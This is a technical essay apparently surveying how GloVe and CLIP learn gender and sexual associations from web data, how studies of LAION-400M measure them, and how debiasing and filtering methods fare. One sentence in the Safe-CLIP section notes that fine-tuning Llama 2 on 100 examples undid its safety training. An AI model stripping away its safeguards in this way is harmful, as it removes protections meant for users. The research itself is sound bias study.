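Suppose 1 percent of the images in a collection are sexual, but 280 of the 1,000 captions containing a certain word belong to sexual images. The word then accompanies sexual images 28 times as often as chance predicts, and the natural logarithm of 28 is 3.33. If 10 of the 1,000 captions belonged to sexual images, the ratio would be 1 and its logarithm 0. Similarly, if two words in GloVe's co-occurrence table appeared together 28 times as often as chance predicts, their ideal dot product would be 3.33 higher.

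Suppose that ordinary pictures of women make up 10 percent of the collection and have another 700 of the 1,000 captions. Their ratio is 7, with a logarithm of 1.95. If CLIP distinguished images only by these types, a search for the word would rank the sexual pictures first, even though ordinary pictures have two and a half times as many captions with the word. At a scale factor of 100, the difference in cosine would be 0.014. This may partly explain why the search page for LAION-400M returned pornography for innocent words in 2021.

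### Where the comparison weakens

The formulas show that similar data can produce similar associations, but not that GloVe and CLIP were trained on similar data. GloVe's co-occurrence counts came from the text of a web crawl, while CLIP's image-text pairs came from targeted searches, so a word could appear with sexual material often in one source and rarely in the other.

Filtering also changes the data, sometimes in an unexpected direction. If a filter removed nine tenths of the sexual images at random, sexual images would account for 28 of the remaining 748 captions in the example and 0.1 percent of the whole collection, so the ratio would rise from 28 to 37. A model would have fewer sexual images to learn from, but its ideal association would be no weaker.

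GloVe merges all the contexts of "teen" into one vector, while CLIP's text encoder reads the whole caption. CLIP can therefore learn to associate "teen" with sexual images in a pornographic title and with bookshelves in "teen reading list". Its response to a short prompt such as "a photo of a teen" depends on which captions it treats as similar, which the formula doesn't determine.

No real model reaches the ideal either. GloVe is trained on counts of how often pairs of words recur, but most image-caption pairs occur only once, so CLIP has to generalise from similar pairs. The ideal score for a pair that never occurs is minus infinity, which a cosine can't represent. Each vector also has only a few hundred numbers, which is too few to fit every ratio among hundreds of millions of pairs.

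Association tests that compare an image with a text in CLIP use the same cosine similarity that training adjusted. Tests on GloVe are less direct. GloVe's training formula relates one word's centre vector to another word's neighbour vector, but the tests compare the published vectors, which are close when two words share contexts. Tests that compare two texts in CLIP are also indirect, because training adjusted the similarity between images and texts, not between texts. This matters for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which uses CLIP's text encoder without its image encoder.

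### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

To compare a model with its data, researchers need to know who appears in the images, and captions often omit this information. Girrbach and colleagues therefore labelled the people in LAION-400M automatically. The object detector YOLO11 drew 276.8 million boxes around people, according to the paper's main text (an appendix gives 267.4 million). A person checked 200 images and found the boxes correct in 82.5 percent of them. In 10 percent, a box surrounded something that was not a person, and in 7.5 percent the detector had missed someone.

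The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because programs could not reliably recognise gender in boxes that small. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

The researchers produced gender labels by having three AI models that accept both images and text sort 3 million boxes into female, male, mixed and unclear. They chose 100,000 of these boxes, nearly all with unanimous labels, and used most of them to train a smaller classifier, which then labelled the whole dataset. The classifier agreed with the three models on 97.2 percent of the boxes held back for testing. This overstates how well it agreed with them overall, because the test left out nearly all the boxes on which the three models had disagreed, about a quarter of the original 3 million. On two other datasets labelled by people, the classifier was right 95 and 90 percent of the time.

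Two people also labelled 648 images from LAION-400M. They never labelled someone "female" whom the classifier had labelled "male", or the reverse. They sometimes chose "unclear" where the classifier had assigned a gender based on the clothes of someone mostly hidden. The labels describe how people look to others and have no category for non-binary people.

By these labels, 42 percent of the boxes show men and 35 percent show women. Only 17 percent of the images show both, so most captions of people accompany pictures of one gender, and a model can learn to associate the words in those captions with that gender.

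### What the linear fit measures

Girrbach and colleagues then tested how well these counts predict a model's associations. For a word such as "sailor", they took the images that have the word in their captions and show only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women. They compared this share with the word's effect size *d* in CLIP, which is positive if the word lies closer to pictures of women than to pictures of men.

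They did this for 2,261 social categories, mainly roles and occupations, and separately for 356 words from So-B-IT, a list Hamidieh and colleagues compiled to test CLIP for social bias. For the social categories, a straight-line fit accounted for 71 percent of the variation in CLIP's scores when the test photographs came from LAION-400M, and 57 and 64 percent with two other sets of photographs. The fit was weaker for So-B-IT, perhaps because many of its adjectives also describe things other than people.

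For Stable Diffusion, the researchers generated 100 pictures for each word with versions 1.1 and 1.4, and counted how many showed women. The line explained 64 percent of the variation in these counts for version 1.1 and 63 percent for version 1.4. Summarising all their results, the researchers say that it predicts 60 to 70 percent of the models' gender bias.

This percentage describes differences between words, not the amount of bias. Suppose women appear in 30, 50 and 70 percent of the training images for three occupations, and a generator draws women in 10, 50 and 90 percent of its pictures. A straight line fits these points perfectly, although the generator has doubled each occupation's distance from an even split. The fit can therefore be good even when the model amplifies bias. Girrbach and colleagues noticed something like this in Stable Diffusion, which drew mostly men for many categories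 whose training images mostly showed women.

The remaining 30 to 40 percent need not come from the model. Labelling errors and small samples both reduce the fit. With 100 usable captions, chance alone can shift the share of women by about ten percentage points in either direction. Words can also acquire a gender association indirectly, by appearing in captions with other words that have one. The researchers consider this a more promising explanation than a nonlinear relationship, because fitting curves instead of a straight line accounted for only one to three percentage points more.

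### Why a good fit is not proof of cause

The fit is what we would expect if CLIP learned its associations from the data, but other explanations are possible. Stereotypes about sailors and nurses appear all over the web, so a model trained on one large collection will probably match the counts from another. For example, Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, yet counts from LAION-400M predicted its output about as well as they predicted CLIP's scores. This is unsurprising because both datasets come from the same archive, but it means the fit can't identify which images a model learned its associations from.

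A useful test would compare the LAION-400M counts with the biases of CLIP models trained on unrelated datasets. If the fit were as good as it is for models trained on LAION-400M, it would mainly reflect stereotypes common to the whole web, whereas a clearly worse fit would mean that the choice of dataset matters.

A model's biases could also affect the training data. LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to select its image-caption pairs, so CLIP's biases may have influenced which captions were kept. The biases of a new CLIP model trained on LAION would then match those in the data partly because an older CLIP had helped select the data. Comparing the same counts before and after filtering would measure this effect.

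The evidence that training data causes bias is stronger for word vectors than for CLIP. Brunet and colleagues removed documents from the training data, retrained GloVe, and found that the association of men with science changed as predicted. Girrbach and colleagues did not retrain CLIP.

### Crime-related and sexual words

In LAION-400M, men are more closely linked to crime than women are. Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for 63 crime-related words and compared the people in the matching images with those in the whole dataset. The share of men was 57 percent higher than expected. If single-gender images were evenly split between women and men, men would appear in about 79 percent of those with crime words. The share of people labelled Middle Eastern was about three times as high as expected, and the share labelled Black was 51 percent higher. Excluding neutral captions, 21 percent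 of captions for pictures of women were negative, compared with 33 percent for men.

Of the 59 crime words common enough to test, all but "felony" were associated with men in both the captions and CLIP. This agrees with the early test in which OpenAI's CLIP gave crime-related labels to men more often than to women. The captions predicted that crime words as a whole would lean towards men in CLIP, but they were a poor guide to which words would lean most. The same could be true of sexual words, even if the overall fit is good.

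The fit has no separate result for sexual words. Even if it did, that result would not answer the main question, because the fit measures whether a word accompanies pictures of women or of men, not whether those pictures are sexual. "Girl" would score just as strongly female on both measures if every picture of a girl in the dataset were a school portrait.

Girrbach and colleagues provide the closest evidence on sexual content. They scored the captions in their whole copy of LAION-400M for hatefulness, using a program that Birhane and colleagues had run on samples of LAION captions in 2023. Captions for pictures of women scored higher than captions for pictures of men, and many of the highest-scoring captions were sexual. The program's developers had trained it to detect hatred of women and immigrants, so it may miss equally hateful captions about men. The result supports the audits' account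 of the data, but the researchers did not test whether it predicts sexual associations in CLIP.

Most of the material needed to test whether CLIP's sexual associations with words follow its training data is already public. For each word, a researcher could calculate what share of the captions containing it belong to sexual images, then compare that share with how close CLIP places the word to a separate set of sexual images. The image labels should come from people or from a classifier not built on CLIP, so that CLIP's own associations don't influence them.

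### Comparing models trained on different data

Another approach compares finished models to see which differences in their training are associated with more bias. Ghate and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects of the dataset, its size, the model's architecture and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) across their 131 CLIP models. The dataset was the strongest predictor of the effect size *d*. Dataset size, architecture and the number of parameters had no significant effect.

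The baseline for comparing datasets was Conceptual 12M, a collection of 12 million image-text pairs whose makers replaced people's names with a generic word for a person. Models trained on data from DFN, in which a neural network selects the pairs, had an average *d* 0.61 higher than the baseline. The difference was 0.35 for OpenAI's secret collection and 0.33 for LAION's public one, so these two produced almost the same average bias. The tests concern associations with pleasantness rather than sex.

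The averages include tests of whether a model associates pleasantness more with flowers than with insects, and more with musical instruments than with weapons. These make up eight of the 26 tests, and models that recognise images better tend to score higher on them. DFN's high figure may therefore partly reflect more accurate models. Running the regression on only the tests about people would show how much of the figure this explains.

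Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) reached a seemingly opposite result about selected data in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. They tested 194 models for reliance on misleading cues. One test was to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, where few of the men are blond. A model that uses gender as a clue will fail on blond men, so they scored each model on the group it handled worst. A DFN dataset gave the best average score.

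The two results can both be right, because a model can recognise a blond man and still associate women with pleasant words. This is a reason not to treat bias as a single quantity that a better dataset raises or lowers. Sarridis and colleagues also found that models trained on more data tended to cope better with misleading cues, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.41 in their two tests. The number of parameters correlated with performance on the hair test (0.48), but hardly at all on a harder test with two misleading cues (0.05).

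*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compared fewer models but matched them more closely. It used two sizes of CLIP trained on OpenAI's 400 million pairs, LAION-400M or LAION-2B, and tested how unevenly each model gave people labels about crime, warmth and competence. The table shows the gap between women and men for crime labels. A score of 0.5 means that one gender received the label 50 percent more often than the other, but the score does not show which. PATA is a set of photographs of people in settings such as offices and laboratories.

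| Model | Photographs | OpenAI's data | LAION-400M | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | FairFace | 1.19 | 0.45 | 1.07 |
| ViT-B/32 | PATA | 1.09 | 1.86 | 1.98 |
| ViT-L/14 | FairFace | 0.23 | 2.18 | 2.65 |
| ViT-L/14 | PATA | 0.20 | 3.10 | 1.24 |

For the larger model, ViT-L/14, changing the source of the training data affected bias more than adding data did. For the smaller model, the effect of the source depended on the photographs. According to the paper's abstract, LAION's data improves gender fairness, but according to its results section, the same data makes models more biased by gender. Three of the four rows in the table support the results section.

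Al Sahili and colleagues also conclude that every measure of bias worsened when LAION grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs, but only 14 of their 24 scores for gender and race rose, and the other 10 fell. There is only one training run for each combination, so some of these changes may be random.

### Whether larger datasets increase bias

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, examined the same increase in data using better-controlled photographs of 597 people with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts. The models had to choose between "human being" and seven offensive labels, including "criminal" and "gorilla". Models trained on more data gave the ape labels a lower probability and "criminal" a higher one.

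The overall result for "criminal" combines opposite changes in larger and smaller models. The probability of the label rose by 65 percent for Black men and 69 percent for Latino men in the larger models, but fell by 20 and 47 percent, respectively, in the smaller ones. Al Sahili and colleagues also found that the racial gap in crime labels on the FairFace photographs widened in the larger model and narrowed in the smaller one. However, both teams tested publicly released OpenCLIP models, so the agreement may come from the same few training runs.

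Little evidence supports the increase for larger models. The two ViT-L/14 versions trained on LAION-400M are successive snapshots of one training run, which the researchers compared with a single run on LAION-2B. The LAION-2B run also processed more than twice as many pairs, and LAION had used a looser CLIP filter for the larger dataset. Any of these differences could have contributed to the increase. Several runs on random samples of different sizes from one dataset would isolate the effect of dataset size.

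A model may also learn subtler stereotypes from a larger dataset. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 43 CLIP models form the same impressions of faces as people do. Human-like impressions of trustworthiness and sexuality, which a face doesn't reveal, appeared only in models trained on the largest dataset. Dataset size also predicted how closely a model's overall pattern of impressions matched the human one. The study doesn't test sexualisation, because guessing someone's sexuality from their face is different from treating them as a sexual object.

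Studies that compare data sources agree that the choice of dataset affects bias, but the evidence on dataset size is much less consistent. A possible reason is that adding more pairs of the same kind does not change the ratios in CLIP's formula, so it should not change the ideal associations. But more pairs can help a model fit those ratios more closely, and the last patterns it learns would be faint ones, such as those behind impressions of trustworthiness. This would also explain why size has little effect on strong associations that a model can already learn well from a smaller dataset.

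### Retraining on altered data

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, come closest to testing whether training data causes bias. They trained more than 150 models, changing the data to balance how often women and men appear and how closely each gender is linked to particular occupations. Balancing reduced the models' bias but did not make their behaviour fair. The data therefore causes at least part of this kind of bias. The remaining bias could also come from the data, because balancing the labelled attributes may leave other clues to gender, such as clothes or surroundings. The experiments covered stereotypes such as those about occupations but not sexual content.

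A similar experiment for sexual associations would train the same CLIP model from scratch on several versions of LAION-400M:

| Version of the data | What it would test |
|---|---|
| All pairs | The starting level of the association |
| Without sexual images | Whether pornography itself is the source |
| Without sexual captions | Whether offensive text on ordinary pictures is the source |
| Without either | Whether a bias remains when both are gone |
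| Without an equal number of random pairs | Whether merely shrinking the dataset has an effect |

Each version would need several training runs, so that the researchers would not mistake random differences between runs for effects of the data. They could then compare how close each model places words for girls and boys, and for women and men, to a fixed set of sexual images. If the association disappeared in the second version, pornographic images would be the main source. If it disappeared only in the third, the main source would be the captions. If it remained in the fourth, the model must have learned it from milder material, such as fashion and advertising photographs, or from sexual pairs that the filters missed.

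None of the studies described here includes this experiment. The main difficulty would be finding the sexual pairs, because the dataset's tags are unreliable. The removed images would probably make up well under 1 percent of the dataset, so a large change in the association would be hard to attribute to anything else. The result would apply directly to models trained on LAION-400M. For OpenAI's CLIP, it would show what effect such pairs can have, but not how many OpenAI used.

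## Attempts to remove the associations

Developers can try to remove an association without knowing which pages or captions produced it. They can edit a model's vectors after training, train the model further on corrected examples, or filter the data before training. Most of the methods described here improved the score their designers chose, but the designers rarely checked whether words for women still lead to sexual content more often than words for men.

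### Subtracting gender from word vectors

The best-known way of editing vectors comes from the 2016 study of the "homemaker" analogy. Bolukbasi and colleagues started with ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John". For each pair, they subtracted one word's vector from the other's. The ten difference vectors don't point in exactly the same direction, partly because words have other meanings ("man" is also a verb), so they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction, *g*, accounted for most of the variation, and they treated it as the direction of gender.

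Their method, called hard debiasing, first removes the gender component from every word that isn't gendered by definition. If *w* and *g* both have length 1, the new vector is:

$$w' = \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{\|w - (w \cdot g)\,g\|}$$

The product *w · g* measures how far the word's vector points along the gender direction. Subtracting that part leaves a vector at right angles to *g*, and the division restores its length to 1. This step removes the gender component from "nurse" but not from "queen".

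The method then adjusts pairs such as "girl" and "boy". It replaces the parts of their vectors outside the gender direction with the average of the two, and places the words at equal distances on either side of the midpoint along that direction. Every neutral word is then equally close to both. If the adjusted pairs included the eight pairs of reference words from the 2022 study of GloVe, every neutral word would have a gender score of exactly zero. A new search for female-associated words would then find hardly any pornographic terms.

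But the averaging doesn't separate "girl" from those terms. Suppose that, outside the gender direction, a sexual word has a similarity of 0.50 to "girl" and 0.30 to "boy". After the adjustment, its similarity to both is about 0.40, so it is closer to "boy" than before and still fairly close to "girl". The gender score doesn't capture this because it measures only the difference between the two similarities.

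### What remains after the subtraction

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested how much gender information remains in the debiased vectors. They took the 500 words most associated with women before debiasing and the 500 most associated with men, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. They used k-means to sort the 1,000 words into two groups. The groups matched the words' original gender associations with 99.9 percent accuracy using the original vectors, and still 92.5 percent using the debiased ones. Random groups would give about 50 percent.

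They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and had it predict the original gender association of 4,000 others. It was right 98.3 percent of the time before debiasing and 88.9 percent after. With another method, which confines gender to a single number in each GloVe vector so that users can delete it, the classifier was still right 96.5 percent of the time.

The reason is that removing one direction hardly changes how close neutral words are to each other. Suppose two sexual words have a cosine similarity of 0.70, and each has a gender component of 0.30. That is a large component, since occupations in the Google News vectors average 0.08. After the subtraction, their similarity is:

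$$\frac{0.70 - 0.30 \times 0.30}{1 - 0.30^2} \approx 0.67$$

Sexual words that lie close together would therefore stay close together. The 2022 study formed its clusters without using the gender scores, so the same clustering would probably still find the pornographic groups in debiased GloVe vectors. "Teen" and "Asian" would remain in them, because they are tied to pornography mostly by the vocabulary they share with it, and little of that lies along the gender direction. Software that learned to treat some words in the group as signs of pornography could still treat "teen" as one, even though the vectors would pass a test for gender bias.

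Gonen and Goldberg did not test sexual words separately, so this is a prediction from the geometry. Repeating the 2022 clustering on debiased vectors would test the prediction.

Some of the grouping that Gonen and Goldberg found is harmless. Their most female-associated words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which are related in meaning regardless of attitudes towards women. Bolukbasi and colleagues deliberately kept such links, for example among fashion words. They also recognised that some links between neutral words come from gender. "Receptionist" lies closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67 percent of its similarity to "softball" to gender. A useful embedding should keep pornographic terms together because they share a subject. The problem is that innocent words also appear among them, and a method aimed at gender won't necessarily move those words away.

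### Redirecting sexual content in CLIP

In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) tried to remove sexual and violent content from CLIP itself. They built 165,000 sets, each with a harmless photograph, its caption, an unsafe version of the caption and an unsafe picture to match. To write the unsafe captions, they trained the language model Llama 2 on 100 examples, which was enough to undo its safety training. They then used an image generator to make the unsafe pictures. The sets are spread roughly equally across 20 categories, including sexual content, nudity, violence, theft and weapons.

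The researchers then trained CLIP further so that its encoders would ignore the unsafe part of an input. For the text encoder, with *T₀* as the original and *T* as the new version, the goal is:

$$T(t^{\text{unsafe}}) \approx T_0(t^{\text{safe}}), \qquad T(t^{\text{safe}}) \approx T_0(t^{\text{safe}})$$

The left-hand condition moves an unsafe caption to where the original CLIP placed its harmless counterpart. The right-hand condition keeps harmless captions where they were, so that programs built on CLIP continue to work. The image encoder is trained in a corresponding way, and additional loss terms keep images aligned with captions.

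Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) found in *SafeR-CLIP* that many of these pairs were poorly matched. One pairs a caption about a man stealing from a cash register with a harmless caption about a man on a snowboard. Training CLIP to treat such captions as equivalent damages what it has learned. SafeR-CLIP instead moves each unsafe caption towards the most similar harmless caption in the whole dataset. It also starts with the easiest pairs and no longer pushes unsafe inputs away from other harmless captions that might suit them.

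Yousaf and colleagues retrained Safe-CLIP under the same conditions and compared the two with the original CLIP ViT-L/14:

| Test | Original CLIP | Safe-CLIP | SafeR-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images classified correctly, average of 11 datasets | 74.3% | 52.2% | 60.2% |
| Unsafe caption retrieves the matching safe picture | 3.8% | 35.4% | 79.5% |
| Nude photograph retrieves an unsafe text | 94.1% | 13.0% | 10.7% |
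| Unsafe text retrieves a nude photograph | 99.6% | 43.1% | 27.0% |
| Sexual prompts produce sexual images in Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 24.6% | 1.6% | 1.4% |

Both methods greatly reduce sexual output, but even the better one causes CLIP to get about 14 more images wrong in every 100. About half of that loss comes from the further training itself. When the researchers trained CLIP further on the harmless pairs alone, accuracy still fell to 67.3 percent, probably because the new data is much narrower than the original. Redirecting only sexual content might reduce accuracy less than redirecting all 20 categories.

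### Whether the link with women becomes weaker

The sexual inputs in these tests are explicit or come from a list of unsafe prompts, whereas the 2022 warning was about innocent words such as "girl". Safe-CLIP's training treats a caption containing "girl" as harmless, so it is designed to keep the caption's vector where the original CLIP put it. If the original vector is associated with sexual pictures, the training objective preserves that association.

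The effect on image search could be worse. If training fully reached its goal, a sexual photograph of a woman would get almost the same vector as a harmless one. A search for "woman" would then match both about equally well, and the search engine would need another way to exclude the sexual photograph. In practice, the encoders only approach this goal. The unsafe queries in the table don't measure how close they come, but harmless queries on a mixed collection of harmless and sexual images would. The similarity between vectors would also make Safe-CLIP a poor choice for labelling sexual images in a dataset, a task for which LAION used the original CLIP.

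Suppressing sexual content in an image generator can help even if the association remains. Suppose the share of images that were sexualised fell from 42 to 4.2 percent for girls and from 9 to 0.9 percent for boys. Girls would still be almost five times as likely to be sexualised, but there would be 90 percent fewer sexualised images. We can't tell whether this happens, because Yousaf and colleagues don't report results for women and men separately. Repeating the matched prompts for girls and boys in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Safe-CLIP's text encoder would show whether the ratio changes as well as the total.

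### Balancing women and men in CLIP's search results

Another group of methods tries to make CLIP treat women and men alike. Researchers usually test these methods by searching a set of photographs with neutral phrases and counting the women and men in the results. The usual score, MaxSkew, is the natural logarithm of the most over-represented group's share divided by its intended share. If the target is half women and half men, a score of 0.218 means that one gender makes up about 62 percent of the results, and a score of 0.080 means about 54 percent.

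Biased-prompts is the method most similar to hard debiasing. It uses gendered phrases to find unwanted directions in CLIP's text vectors and then removes them. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, argue that changing only the text vectors damages CLIP because images and captions are no longer aligned. They also found that CLIP's image and text encoders have different biases. In their association tests, for example, images showed a significant link between men and careers.

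Zhang and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and trained a small extra network that estimates the gender-related part of each image or text vector and subtracts it. Part of the training uses pairs of captions such as "a photo of a male dancer" and "a photo of a female dancer", whose vectors should become interchangeable after the subtraction. Another part trains the network to remove corresponding content from images and text.

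*Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (Han, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) argues that most queries need no correction, and describes a program that checks each one. The program finds the best match for the query, such as a photograph for "a photo of a doctor", and compares how well that photograph fits the query with how well it fits general descriptions of women and men. If the gap is below 0.02, the program treats the match as influenced by gender. It then adjusts the encoder in ten small steps, rewarding good matches and penalising whichever gender dominates the top 1,024 results, and restores the original encoder before the next query.

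The table gives the results for gender with CLIP ViT-B/16. The joint and selective methods used FairFace as training or reference data. FACET contains full-body photographs instead of close-up faces.

| Method | MaxSkew, FairFace | MaxSkew, UTKFace | MaxSkew, FACET | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.218 | 0.114 | 0.478 | 68.31% |
| Biased-prompts | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.460 | 65.07% |
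| Joint debiasing | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.446 | 68.05% |
| Selective debiasing | 0.082 | 0.030 | 0.114 | 70.32% |

Joint debiasing works well on faces and barely reduces accuracy, but it does little for full-body photographs. The selective method helps with both. With UTKFace as its reference data, it reduced the FACET score even further, to 0.053, and the UTKFace score to 0.051. Its gain in accuracy comes mostly from a larger CLIP model that supplies the rewards. When a model of the same size supplied them, accuracy rose only to 68.74 percent. Deciding query by query whether to apply the correction also helps preserve accuracy. In a test on age bias, correcting every query cut ImageNet accuracy to about 54 percent. However, a corrected query takes 467 milliseconds instead of 4.5.

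Neither the joint nor the selective method was evaluated on sexual associations, although Han and colleagues cite the 2022 experiments on objectification as evidence of CLIP's biases. MaxSkew couldn't detect these associations anyway, because it doesn't measure whether the pictures are sexual. A search for "sexy person" could get a perfect score by returning equal numbers of women and men, even if the women wore far less than the men. An even split between the sexes is also the wrong target for a search for "girl", which should return girls.

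Han and colleagues tested queries that name a gender, and their program only slightly reduced the share of top-ten results with the requested gender, from 69 to 67 percent. That is useful for someone searching for "female doctor", but it does not show which pictures of female doctors come first. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) also reports lower MaxSkew. Changing the text encoder worked better in one version of CLIP, and changing the image encoder in another. Remedies for sexual associations may also have to differ between models.

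### Filtering sexual images out of the training data

Removing sexual images before training can also remove images of women. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how this happened in 2022 with the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2. The company trained classifiers to find violent and sexual images, starting with a few hundred examples of each category and adding difficult cases that people had labelled. It set the thresholds to catch as many of these images as possible. The filters removed about 5 percent of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not break any rule.

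To test the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained one version of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, on the unfiltered data and another on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version generated more images of men than of women, and the filtered version generated almost only men. OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14 percent and of "man" by 6 percent.

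Those percentages are too small to explain the CEO pictures on their own. If 20 percent of CEO pictures showed women, and the filters removed 14 percent of the pictures of women and 6 percent of the pictures of men, women would still appear in 18.6 percent of the remaining pictures. The filters may have removed pictures of female executives at a higher rate, or the generator may have exaggerated a small change. OpenAI published no count of the CEO images that would show which of these happened.

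OpenAI suggests two reasons for the unequal losses. The original data may show women in sexual contexts more often, and the classifiers may themselves be biased, as later checks of other NSFW classifiers indicate. These reasons are connected, because a filter that learns from such data can use gender as a clue. Suppose that 10 percent of the women's pictures and 2 percent of the men's in a collection are sexual, and that bare shoulders are five times as common in sexual pictures as in others. By Bayes' rule, a picture with bare shoulders has a 36 percent chance of being sexual if it shows a woman and a 9 percent chance if it shows a man. A filter that removes everything above 20 percent would delete the women's pictures with bare shoulders, including the harmless ones, and keep the men's, even though its estimates are correct for that collection.

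OpenAI compensated by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its example, a filter removes 75 percent of the dogs and 50 percent of the cats from a balanced collection, so counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. For real images, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and used the odds as the weight:

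$$\text{weight} = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{filtered} \mid \text{image})}$$

An image with an 80 percent probability of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 4. This weighting reduced the changes in the frequencies of "man" and "woman" to within 1 percent, and the generator behaved more like the one trained on unfiltered data.

The method restores how often women appear in the data, but it may change how they are depicted. Images that resemble those the filter removed get a high weight, so an image of a woman in a bikini could count for more than one of a woman in an office. OpenAI reduced this risk by keeping the classifier simple, so that it would recognise broad categories and not the filter's exact rule. But the classifier was built on a small CLIP model, which may have its own associations between women and sexual content. Counting "woman" in captions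 would not reveal such a shift, but it would be visible in a comparison of clothing in the weighted and unweighted images.

Filtering the training data also leaves much of a model's ability to recognize sexual content in place. Yousaf and colleagues tested a CLIP model trained on DataComp-1B, a large dataset filtered for NSFW content. Given a nude photograph, the model still retrieved an unsafe text 87 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for OpenAI's CLIP. OpenAI's filters for DALL·E 2 checked only images, so they would have missed sexual captions on ordinary photographs.

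OpenAI loosened the filters for DALL·E 3. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* explains that this enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women, who were over-represented in the sexual images that the filters removed. The looser filters presumably also let more sexual images into training. OpenAI relied on further safeguards in the finished product, including having ChatGPT refuse some requests before they reach the image generator.
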